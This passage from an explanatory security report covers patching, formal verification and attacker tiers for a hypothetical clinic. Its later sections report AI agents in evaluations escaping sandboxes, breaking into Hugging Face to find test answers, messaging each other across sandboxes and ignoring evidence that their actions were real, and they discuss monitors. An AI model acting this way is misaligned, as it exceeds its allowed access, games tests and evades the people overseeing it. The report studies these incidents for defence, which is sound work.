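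Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were real, and that owners would have to patch much faster if such models became widely available. Its distinction matters for the exposure window because attackers still have to write an exploit after a patch comes out.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites whose server language is known. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released patches for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without a password.

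The fix was the slowest step. A PHP developer noticed signs of one of the problems in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Nobody had shown how to attack it, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the maintainers could not agree on one. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif demonstrated an attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day.

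The maintainers then made the repair their top priority, but it still took 71 days. They also had to handle many other reports, including more than 100 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

Meanwhile, the people who knew about the flaws were under an embargo, an agreement to keep them secret until the patch was ready. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives a timeline of how the embargo failed. On October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The next morning, another company released software containing the fix more than six hours early. Fastly, which filters web traffic, saw the first scanning tool named after the flaws ten hours before the official release.

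Somebody may have known about the PHP2Shell flaw before its disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and millions later.

Most of the published attack programs, many of them written with AI, did not work reliably on real systems, according to a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). One reason is that modern systems place a program's code at random positions in memory, and an attack usually has to work out where. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26, researchers had seen successful attacks on a decoy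 server that its owner had deliberately made easy to break into, but no mass exploitation.

By October 26, the security company Trail of Bits already had a better attack, still unreleased, that its chief executive said worked on ordinary production servers. Criminals and spies partly caught up. From October 30, attackers used the flaws against Check Point security gateways, and others broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

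Some experts therefore thought the alarm was overblown. They have a point about the damage, but website owners could not have known in advance that most attacks would fail. For an auditor, the case shows a long delay between attempted and successful attacks. The first attempt came before the patch, and the first attacks that worked on real targets came days later. Better AI models could shorten that delay.

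### How fast owners installed the patch

IPinfo checked tens of thousands of websites every day after the PHP release. It started with sites that did not yet show a fixed version on October 22, and compared hosting companies that update PHP for their customers with cloud servers whose owners install their own updates.

| Who installs updates | Fixed after 2 days | Fixed after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
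| Hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Owner of a cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Neither group fits a constant half-life. After the first two days, cloud owners slowed so much that their remaining unpatched sites halved only about every 67 days. At the initial pace, 61% of their sites would have had the fix after two weeks. The careful owners patched at once, and many of the others may never patch. A formula that fits the first few days therefore overestimates how many sites are patched later.

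The true shares are somewhat higher, because some suppliers repair PHP without changing the version number that a server reports. But IPinfo found too few such systems among the cloud servers to explain most of the gap.

About 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that reveal their version run PHP 8.1 or older, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. These versions received no official release that fixed the flaw, so the services' owners had to patch the source code, get a fix from another supplier or move to a newer version of PHP, which can break a website.

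IPinfo found that owners of other systems acted quickly when a deadline or an attack forced them to. When Chrome was about to stop trusting a certificate that many US universities relied on, the share of university addresses using it fell from 88% to 9% in a week. After attackers tampered with refrigerators in French supermarkets, owners disconnected about 90% of the exposed control panels within a month, though most of these owners had not installed a fix.

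Even a quick patch cannot undo a theft that has already happened. One form of the PHP attack could read passwords and keys from a server's memory without leaving a program behind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*. If the clinic's server was open to attack for two days, the clinic has to change its passwords and end all active logins as well as install the patch. Until it does, an intruder can use stolen credentials to log back in.

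### Repairs that break things

Patching faster carries its own risk, because every patch changes a working system. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

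Only the NSA's outage has been linked to patching. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. According to IPinfo, she said only that patching had kept some systems from coming back up. Either way, the cluster of outages is poor evidence that hasty repairs are causing widespread failures.

The clinic can estimate when it makes sense to install an update without testing it first. Suppose one update in 200 stops its systems for a day, and a week of testing would catch the bad ones. Without testing, the clinic then loses an average of about 7 minutes of work per update. Suppose also that a break-in would stop the clinic for 20 days, and that if attackers exploit a flaw at all, they have a 1% chance of reaching the clinic during the week of testing. By waiting, the clinic then loses an average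 of about 4 minutes of work for a typical flaw, which has a 1.4% chance of being exploited, and nearly 5 hours for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

On these invented figures, the clinic should test ordinary updates first and install urgent ones immediately. The choice for ordinary updates is close. If a faster attacker raised the chance of a break-in during testing from 1% to 2%, waiting would lose the clinic 8 minutes, and it should install ordinary updates without testing too.

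Disconnecting a system is another quick response, but it stops the service, just as a bad patch does. During the PHP emergency, the Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution. ITPro reports that Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site with its own advice about the flaws.

### Defences that fail against a faster attacker

The assumption behind monthly patching is the easiest to test. If a patch appears on a random day and the clinic installs updates every 30 days, the clinic has a 93% chance of still being unprotected on day 2 but is always protected by day 40. Against an attacker who needs 40 days, the schedule leaves a margin of 10 days, or about 0.4 doublings. The steady attacker eliminates that margin in ten weeks. Attackers who start within days have already eliminated it, so the assumption fails for any flaw they choose to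 attack.

People who review alerts have even less time. Mandiant found that attackers who broke in handed access to other attackers in 22 seconds, so an analyst who opens an alert after 10 minutes is too late to prevent that. A program has to make the first response, such as cutting off a suspicious login, and people can investigate afterwards.

A long embargo can fail because somebody else finds the flaw before it ends. If the chance of independent discovery is 1% a week, it adds up to about 10% over a ten-week embargo, roughly the length of the one for PHP. If AI makes discovery ten times as likely each week, the ten-week total rises to 65%, and the maintainers would have to finish in one week to bring it back to 10%. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP problem on the same day, so independent discovery is possible, but one case isn't enough to estimate the rate. The rate would also depend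 on whether the supply of flaws eventually runs out and whether defenders get the best models first.

### Defences that speed does not weaken

A physical delay lasts as long for a fast attacker as for a slow one. If the clinic's bank holds every large payment to a new recipient for 24 hours, an intruder who takes over the clinic's computer in a second still has to wait a day for the money. But somebody at the clinic has to check the payment during that day, preferably by a route the intruder doesn't control, or the bank will send the money when the hold ends.

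Offline copies work in a similar way. Malicious software can scramble every connected disk within minutes, but it can't reach one in a locked cupboard. The clinic would lose only the work done since the last copy. The copy protects the records from destruction but doesn't keep them secret. An intruder who has been present for weeks may also have left a program in it, so the clinic should keep several copies from different dates.

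The copy has to be out of the attacker's reach. Staff at the deployment platform Zeabur replaced a stolen key during an attack, but the next scheduled backup saved the new key where the attacker could read it. The attacker used it a few hours later.

A limit on attempts can be even stronger, if the system that checks each guess also counts the guesses. Suppose the clinic's website gives each patient a random six-digit code and locks the account after ten wrong guesses. An attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting into a particular account, whether the ten guesses take a year or a millisecond. This part of the claim holds fully for random codes, but not for codes that patients choose themselves, because an attacker can try the popular ones first.

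The clinic should also count failed guesses across all accounts, because an attacker who makes ten guesses at each of 50,000 accounts has about a 39% chance of getting into at least one. If the attacker steals the file that the website uses to check the codes, the limit no longer applies, because a computer can try all million possible codes without submitting guesses to the website. A flaw in the code that counts the guesses would also defeat the limit if it let an attacker reset the counter.

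## Checking what a proof of correct code guarantees

The clinic's limit of ten guesses works only if the code counts them correctly. Testers can try thousands of sequences of guesses, but an attacker may find one they missed. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every sequence.

### How a proof covers every attacker

The engineer writes a specification of what the program must do and a machine model, which describes what each instruction does to the computer's memory. The proof shows that the program, running on that model, always meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

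Suppose the clinic's website keeps a number c for each account, starting at 0. When a guess arrives, the code refuses it if c is 10. Otherwise it checks the guess and adds 1 to c if the guess is wrong. The specification says that the website never checks more than ten wrong guesses for one account. The proof needs only two steps:

1. At the start, c is 0 and the website has checked no wrong guesses, so the two numbers are equal.
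2. If they are equal before a guess, they are equal after it. Either c is 10 and nothing changes, or c is at most 9 and a wrong guess raises both numbers by 1.

So the two numbers stay equal however many guesses arrive, and neither can pass 10. In this model an attacker is just a sequence of guesses, and the proof covers every sequence. A more intelligent attacker could choose a different sequence, but no sequence gets past the limit. The claim therefore holds inside the model no matter how fast the attacker improves.

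Real proofs have the same form but far more cases. Slides from Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation give an example from a widely used library for Curve25519. The library stores each large number as five 64-bit numbers, and one function has to compute the remainder when such a number is divided by a prime p, so it has 2^320 possible inputs. If the programmer forgot to carry a digit in one rare case, random tests might never trigger the error, but an attacker who read the code could work out an input that does.

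### What existing proofs established

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program may use. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The developers counted about twenty person-years of work on the proof, which Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports as twenty years, though the calendar time was much shorter. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program and showed that seL4 stops programs from reading each other's data without permission.

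Mozilla wrote in 2020 that Firefox had introduced verified cryptographic code for Curve25519 in version 57 and for the ChaCha20 cipher in version 60. The proofs show that the code calculates correctly, but not that Curve25519 is hard to break. If the rumours about 256-bit curves are true, Curve25519 is weakened even though Firefox's code for it is correct.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents generated about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof about cryptographic code, including ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. Lean checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning.

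Google DeepMind then tried to verify a whole protocol. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the project took four weeks. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the project produced ten theorems about libsignal version 0.105.4, compiled for 64-bit ARM Linux. The properties proved include forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if somebody later steals a key, and post-compromise security, which restores protection after an intruder has had temporary access to the device.

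EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a small test program built around the library, though some headlines announced that Google had proved Signal secure. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* adds that the researchers assumed some cryptographic functions were secure without checking their code. The result is therefore conditional, like a security reduction. The protocol's logic holds outright within the formal model, but the secrecy of a message still depends on the security margins of the underlying ciphers.

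| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel does what its specification says | Faulty hardware, timing leaks, programs that run on the kernel |
| Curve25519 in Firefox | The arithmetic is right for every input | Whether the curve is hard to break, the rest of the browser |
| Signal | Ten properties of the machine code for one-to-one messages | Group chats, the phone apps, key generation, physical leakage |

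To test the system, the DeepMind team put two old Signal bugs back into the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications weren't empty, although the researchers already knew what the bugs were.

A commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) asked, "Who is going to read it all?" A sceptic needs to read only the specifications and the machine model, because Lean has checked the proof steps. These come to about 26,000 lines, which would take one person 130 hours at 200 lines an hour. Reading the whole proof at that rate would take about 16 working years.

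### Proofs of the wrong thing

A program can meet its specification and still not do what its owner wanted. Suppose the clinic's specification allows ten wrong guesses per code instead of per account, and anybody can request a new code. The proof is still valid, but an attacker who requests a new code after every ten guesses has an even chance of getting in after about 69,000 codes, or 19 hours at one code a second. The patient might notice the emailed codes, but perhaps not until the morning.

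An AI system made a mistake like this during the work for *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026). It wrote a protocol in which Alice and Bob computed their shared key from both of their secret strings, although neither had both. Reviewers caught this. Lean can't detect such a mistake by itself, because definitions can be consistent and still describe something nobody could build.

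People can easily do this check themselves for a short theorem, but Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that for a full cryptographic protocol it can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. An attacker can search the same lines for a gap between the specification and the owner's intent.

People can also misread a correct theorem. Anthropic's lattice paper came with a Lean version, but Knodel points out that a verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications people attach to it.

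### Machines that differ from the model

The proof about the clinic's counter assumes that guesses arrive one at a time, but a real server handles many requests at once. If 1,000 guesses arrive together, the server might read c = 0 for all of them before adding to the counter, and then check all 1,000. The attacker's chance of getting in would then rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover a server that handles guesses simultaneously, as the clinic's does.

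Models of protocols can also leave out awkward behaviour. Signal's Double Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation, has to handle messages that arrive out of order. *Automated formal analysis of Signal’s Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) presents the first formal analysis to cover all of its features, including this one, and reports attacks and fixes as well as proofs.

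Hardware designers can also verify the processor's instructions. CHERI is a processor design in which every pointer, the number a program uses to locate something in memory, includes the limits of the region it may access. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked proofs that the design enforces key security properties. These proofs matter because a design flaw would be present in every chip built to that design and probably impossible to repair after sale.

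A chip can follow its published design and still leak secret data. In 2018 researchers described Spectre, an attack on processors that predict which instructions come next and run them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but it leaves traces of secret data in its fast memory. Descriptions of the processor's instructions didn't include those traces, so proofs based on them couldn't rule the attack out.

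### Errors in the checker and the compiler

A faulty proof checker could accept a false proof, so designers put the part that accepts or rejects proofs into a small kernel. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this kernel as a trusted program that checks untrusted proofs. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*), and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

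This cross-checking becomes more important when AI writes the proofs. A person who stumbles on a flaw in the checker will probably report it, but an AI system whose training rewards accepted proofs might learn to exploit it, and it can make millions of attempts.

Most software proofs concern the source code, which a compiler must then translate into machine instructions. A bug in the compiler can reintroduce a flaw that the proof ruled out. Verifying the compiler helps, as tests of CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof, show. In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 300 bugs. They found optimisation errors in every other compiler but none in the part of CompCert that its proof covered, though they did find errors in its unproven parts. More recently, a search with Claude found two bugs, both outside the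 verified code, according to samsclass.info.

Google DeepMind avoided the compiler problem by proving its theorems about the machine code directly. But the team then had to trust its own description of ARM instructions, which AI agents helped write, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Leaks and memory errors

A side channel carries information out of a device by a route other than its intended output. The simplest one is time. Suppose the patient's mail program compares a 16-byte authentication tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first difference. Without timing information, a forger might have to try up to 2^128 tags. But a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject, so the forger can find that byte in at most 256 tries, then the second, and so on. This takes at most 4,096 tries in total, or about 4 million if noise forces the forger to repeat each one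 a thousand times.

The usual fix is to compare all 16 bytes every time. Both versions give the same answers, so both meet a specification that covers only answers. Some verified libraries, including one that Firefox uses, also come with a proof that the sequence of operations doesn't depend on secret data.

A chip's power use leaks information in a similar way. A simple RSA program goes through the secret exponent bit by bit and does an extra multiplication for every 1, which shows up as extra power use. The chip's currents also produce weak radio waves, so an attacker with a small antenna nearby may not need to touch its wires.

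Attackers can also cause errors. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could flip bits in memory it had no permission to change by reading neighbouring rows of the memory chip hundreds of thousands of times. Nearly every proof about software assumes that memory keeps what the program wrote there, and this attack, called Rowhammer, breaks that assumption.

One wrong bit can reveal an RSA key. With the small key from earlier, N = 33, the correct signature on the number 26 is 5. Many devices save time by calculating the signature's remainders for the two secret primes separately and then combining them. Here the remainders are 2 for the prime 3 and 5 for the prime 11. If an error flips one bit and turns the 5 into a 7, the device produces 29, the number below 33 with remainders 2 and 7. The two signatures differ by 24, and the largest number that divides both 24 and 33 is 3, one of the secret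 primes. The calculation is just as easy for a 3,072-bit key. A device can prevent this leak by checking each signature before sending it.

### EUCLEAK and what a better search might find

Security keys are small devices that staff plug into a computer to log in, and many contain Infineon chips. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a way to copy the secret key out of these chips. The flaw it exploits had gone unnoticed for about 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level, according to The Hacker News.

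The chip signs with an elliptic curve and picks a new random number k for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r × d) / k

where h is the fingerprint of the signed data and d is the secret key, and all calculations keep remainders after division by a known number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for d. To divide by k, Infineon's library used a version of Euclid's algorithm whose steps took different times for different values of k. Roche measured them from the chip's radio emissions. He needed the device itself for only a few minutes.

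If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95^80, or less than 2%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 45%. So either each evaluation had a very small chance of success, or the evaluators shared a blind spot. In both cases, the eightieth certificate added little assurance beyond the first.

An AI system could search every library it can read for calculations whose timing depends on a secret, without getting bored or skipping code that others had already checked. This code search is the part most likely to speed up. Confirming a leak still takes a chip, an antenna and somebody to set them up, so the whole process can't become as fast as a search through software alone. A human researcher found EUCLEAK, but it shows that serious flaws can remain in devices that experts have examined many times.

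Owners of affected YubiKeys, a popular brand of security key, can't install a fix because the manufacturer deliberately made the built-in software unchangeable. If the clinic's staff use these keys, a thief who borrows one and has the right equipment can copy it, so the claim that nobody can copy a key is false. EUCLEAK requires physical access to the key, so it doesn't help a remote attacker.

### Can cheap proofs remove most flaws?

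In 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* that AI could make proof the main defence against dangerous AI. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so people can use a proof even if they don't trust the AI system that produced it. And even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted software and hardware to come with proofs that they meet requirements set by people.

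As predicted, AI has made proofs cheaper and faster to produce. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a set of programming problems, at a median of about a dollar and three minutes each. A slide deck by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes a proof about a programming language's safety checks that took 27 working days with AI. Without AI, it was estimated to take five to six months, four to five times as long. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents moved the CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks, although they had the original proof to work from.

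Writing specifications hasn't become easier to the same extent as writing proofs. The Signal researchers wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. If so, even proofs that took no effort would have saved them less than half of their work. The VeriContest problems came with specifications, and the team doesn't know how well its results carry over to customers' code, which lacks them.

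AI could write the specifications too, but then somebody would have to check that they match what people want. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the leaders of the Signal work, doesn't want AI to both set the goals and write the proofs, because it would then be writing its own exam. He favours a compromise in which people review what matters.

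Andrew Dickson raised a deeper objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and applying it to the physical world requires an accurate model of that world and good data about its current state. He argued that nobody has these for most of the threats people worry about. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the real machines to check that they match the ones in the proof.

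Engineers could prove that an infusion pump's software never orders more than 5 millilitres an hour. To conclude that the patient never receives more, they would also have to assume that the motor, valve and tube work as described. Even then, if a nurse enters another patient's dose, the pump will deliver it as specified.

But many software flaws don't involve the physical world or anybody's intentions. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the flaws it fixed each year were memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. The specification for avoiding them is short and nearly the same for every program. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is stronger for flaws like these, while Dickson's is stronger for pumps, power grids and the behaviour of AI systems among people.

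Even for software, the cost of a proof is uncertain. Google hasn't said what the Signal proof cost, and Chaudhuri told Wired that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. The LessWrong post *please measure verification burden* warns that, without measurements, people will design security schemes that depend on proofs too expensive to produce, or leave out proofs that would have been well worth their cost.

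### What to ask about a proof

If the supplier of the clinic's mail program advertises "formally verified encryption", the clinic should ask what the supplier proved. "The program can decrypt whatever it encrypts" is a useful theorem, but it is also true of a program that doesn't encrypt. A theorem about secrecy should include explicit assumptions about what the attacker can see and do.

It should then ask whether the proof's model allows for many requests at once, an attacker who measures time, or memory that changes by itself. A supplier may have good reasons to leave some of these out. For example, an attacker with an antenna is less of a threat to a server in a locked room than to a security key in somebody's pocket.

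The last question is about the trusted base, which includes the proof checker, any part of the program without a proof, the chip, and the people who approved the specification. If the proof covers only the source code, the trusted base also includes the compiler. Each of these has to be assessed separately.

The answers apply to one version of the program. If the supplier updates the program next month without repeating the proof, the theorem will not cover the software the clinic is running.

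## Testing assumptions about isolation, scarce skill and trusted builders

The clinic relies on some things that no theorem covers. It assumes that skilled attackers have richer targets, that its X-ray machine is safe because it has no internet connection, and that whoever built its software wasn't trying to break in.

### How threat models grade attackers

Security planners often sort attackers by the resources behind one operation. The US research organisation RAND (2024) did this for the theft of model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy. It combined money, staff, skill, time and existing access into one scale, so attackers in each tier can do everything those in lower tiers can. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tiers to the theft of AI research ideas.

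| Tier | People and time | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, insiders |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
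| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Insiders are in tier 3, although they have far less money, because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal group.

RAND's experts estimated how likely each tier of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 attack methods. Attackers below tier 4 probably could not carry out eight of these methods, so an owner who expects only such attackers can leave out the defences against those eight.

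These estimates are for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If an amateur has a 1% chance each time, two attempts give a 2% chance and 200 give 87%. AI could therefore make a tier more dangerous just by letting its members try more often.

### Skill for hire

The scale relies on money and skilled labour going together, as they used to. Ten professionals work about 10,000 hours in six months, so tier 3's budget is roughly $100 an hour, and somebody with $10,000 couldn't hire that team.

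Chatbots did not change this much in 2025. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. The effects on completing a whole attack were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and hardly anybody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Half of the people with AI had requests refused.

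RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to AI agents, which run commands themselves instead of advising a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using models available in April 2026 solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A tier 1 budget would pay for the whole set 50 times. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to step in when a process got stuck.

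Those tests show that an attacker no longer needs to know how such an attack works, but not that a novice can now rob a bank. The targets had flaws by design and nobody was defending them, whereas a real organisation might notice an attack and respond.

Harder work still costs money. The operator of the attack on HAWK was not a lattice expert, but the attack took about $100,000 of computing, ten times a tier 2 budget. If the price of such work halved every six months, the attack would fit that budget in about 20 months, although nobody has measured how fast the price of codebreaking falls. An auditor can keep RAND's budgets as a rough guide but should stop relying on its head counts.

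Cheap skill also changes who is worth attacking. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, argues that a lower cost per target brings smaller organisations within range. Suppose the clinic's patient list would earn a thief $2,000 and one attack in ten succeeds. An attack then earns $200 on average, so hiring a professional for $5,000 would lose money, but using a $20 agent would be profitable. Irregular sells security testing and has an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is sound. The clinic's assumption that attackers will choose richer targets instead fails once an attack costs less than it earns on average.

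### What an attacker still cannot rent

Some attacks need more than skill. EUCLEAK, for example, requires physical access to the security key. Tampering with chips before delivery is harder still. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated it much less feasible for tiers 1 and 2, because it requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long presence in the supply chain. An AI system might design a malicious chip quickly, but someone would still have to manufacture it and get it into the target's hardware.

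Better AI doesn't increase the number of insiders, such as the people who have a key to the clinic's records room, but it can make them easier to reach. The same experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every tier, down to the amateur. They said much the same about exposed passwords and wrong settings, which depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. If an AI system sends each of 50 employees a convincing message, and each has a 2% chance of falling for it, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

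Only 20 experts took part, in 2025, and they were considering AI companies. Opinions in RAND's earlier interviews also varied much more about physical and human methods than about digital ones. The ranking is therefore less certain for a clinic.

An organisation can also create new insiders by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to employees who aren't authorised to see it. If the clinic gives an assistant access to every patient file, anyone who can talk to the assistant may gain access to those files too.

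### Boundaries that were never there

Cutting a computer off from every network makes it harder to attack, but a capable attacker may still reach it. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, spread on USB drives to computers without an internet connection at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. RAND includes access to such networks in its list of 38 attack methods. Most systems that people call isolated also have some outside link, perhaps for updates or remote maintenance. The best evidence about such links comes from AI companies, which test their models' hacking skills in sandboxes, computers that are meant to be cut off. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI reached real outside systems.

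According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told its Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, had misunderstood each other. The models used basic methods to break into three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

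The company's review of 141,006 test runs had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In these cases the settings left a way out open, so no model had to defeat a boundary. The assumption of isolation was false from the start, even for a weak attacker, so it doesn't matter how fast the attacker improves. The operator can easily detect such an error by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the test begins.

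### A boundary that models defeated

During a test, OpenAI's models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that fetched it from outside (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

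Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to its security monitoring. An owner who counts monitoring as a second barrier therefore has to check that nobody inside the first barrier can reach it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the problem grew. Agents in different sandboxes were supposed to work alone, but they shared a software service, and in May they began leaving each other messages there. An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access late that month. When the service had an outage in July, the people who handled it didn't know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and the agents were back online within days.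 Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before an alert at OpenAI led the company to investigate.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13. If each had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 70%. Because the agents could share what they learned, one success was enough for all of them. An auditor should therefore treat sandboxes that share a service as one system.

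The agents were mostly trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer but expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

A boundary like OpenAI's holds only while flaws in whatever it leaves exposed are too hard for the models to find. More capable models are more likely to find one, and so are larger numbers of models. A test before the evaluation would have found no open path, so the operator also has to limit what the models can access and monitor what they do with it.

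### Relying on the model to stop

Some tests have no technical boundary between the model and the internet, so the outside world is safe only if the model keeps to its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access when testing it. The model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

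Anthropic first described its own cases as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which reports that Mythos 5 had repeatedly dismissed good evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers replayed the run with clearer evidence, the model still continued, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous.

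In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer rate is better but still too high to rely on the models' restraint as a safeguard. One kind of monitor, which read the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning indicated that no real harm was happening. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

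All these models ran with weaker safeguards than their public versions, and their operators had asked them to attack something. The cases are therefore evidence of what models can do when a boundary fails, but weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

The clinic's X-ray machine probably isn't fully isolated. If the manufacturer maintains it remotely, it has an outside connection, even if the clinic's network diagram doesn't show one. The clinic can check by trying to reach the internet from the machine and listing every service the machine shares with other computers. It can also ask the manufacturer to connect only when someone at the clinic has switched the link on.

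### Thompson's dishonest compiler

Even a machine with no network connection runs software that somebody built elsewhere. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained why reading the source code isn't enough to tell whether that software is safe. His example was a compiler written in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next.

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. The login program's source stays clean, but anybody who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
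2. The attacker adds another change. Whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, which produces a dishonest compiler, and then deletes both changes from the source.
4. Somebody later compiles the clean source with the dishonest compiler, which inserts both changes again.

Every later version made this way is also compromised, although none of the source code contains anything suspicious. Reading it more carefully won't reveal the fault, which exists only in the compiled program.

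### Wheeler's answer and the independence it needs

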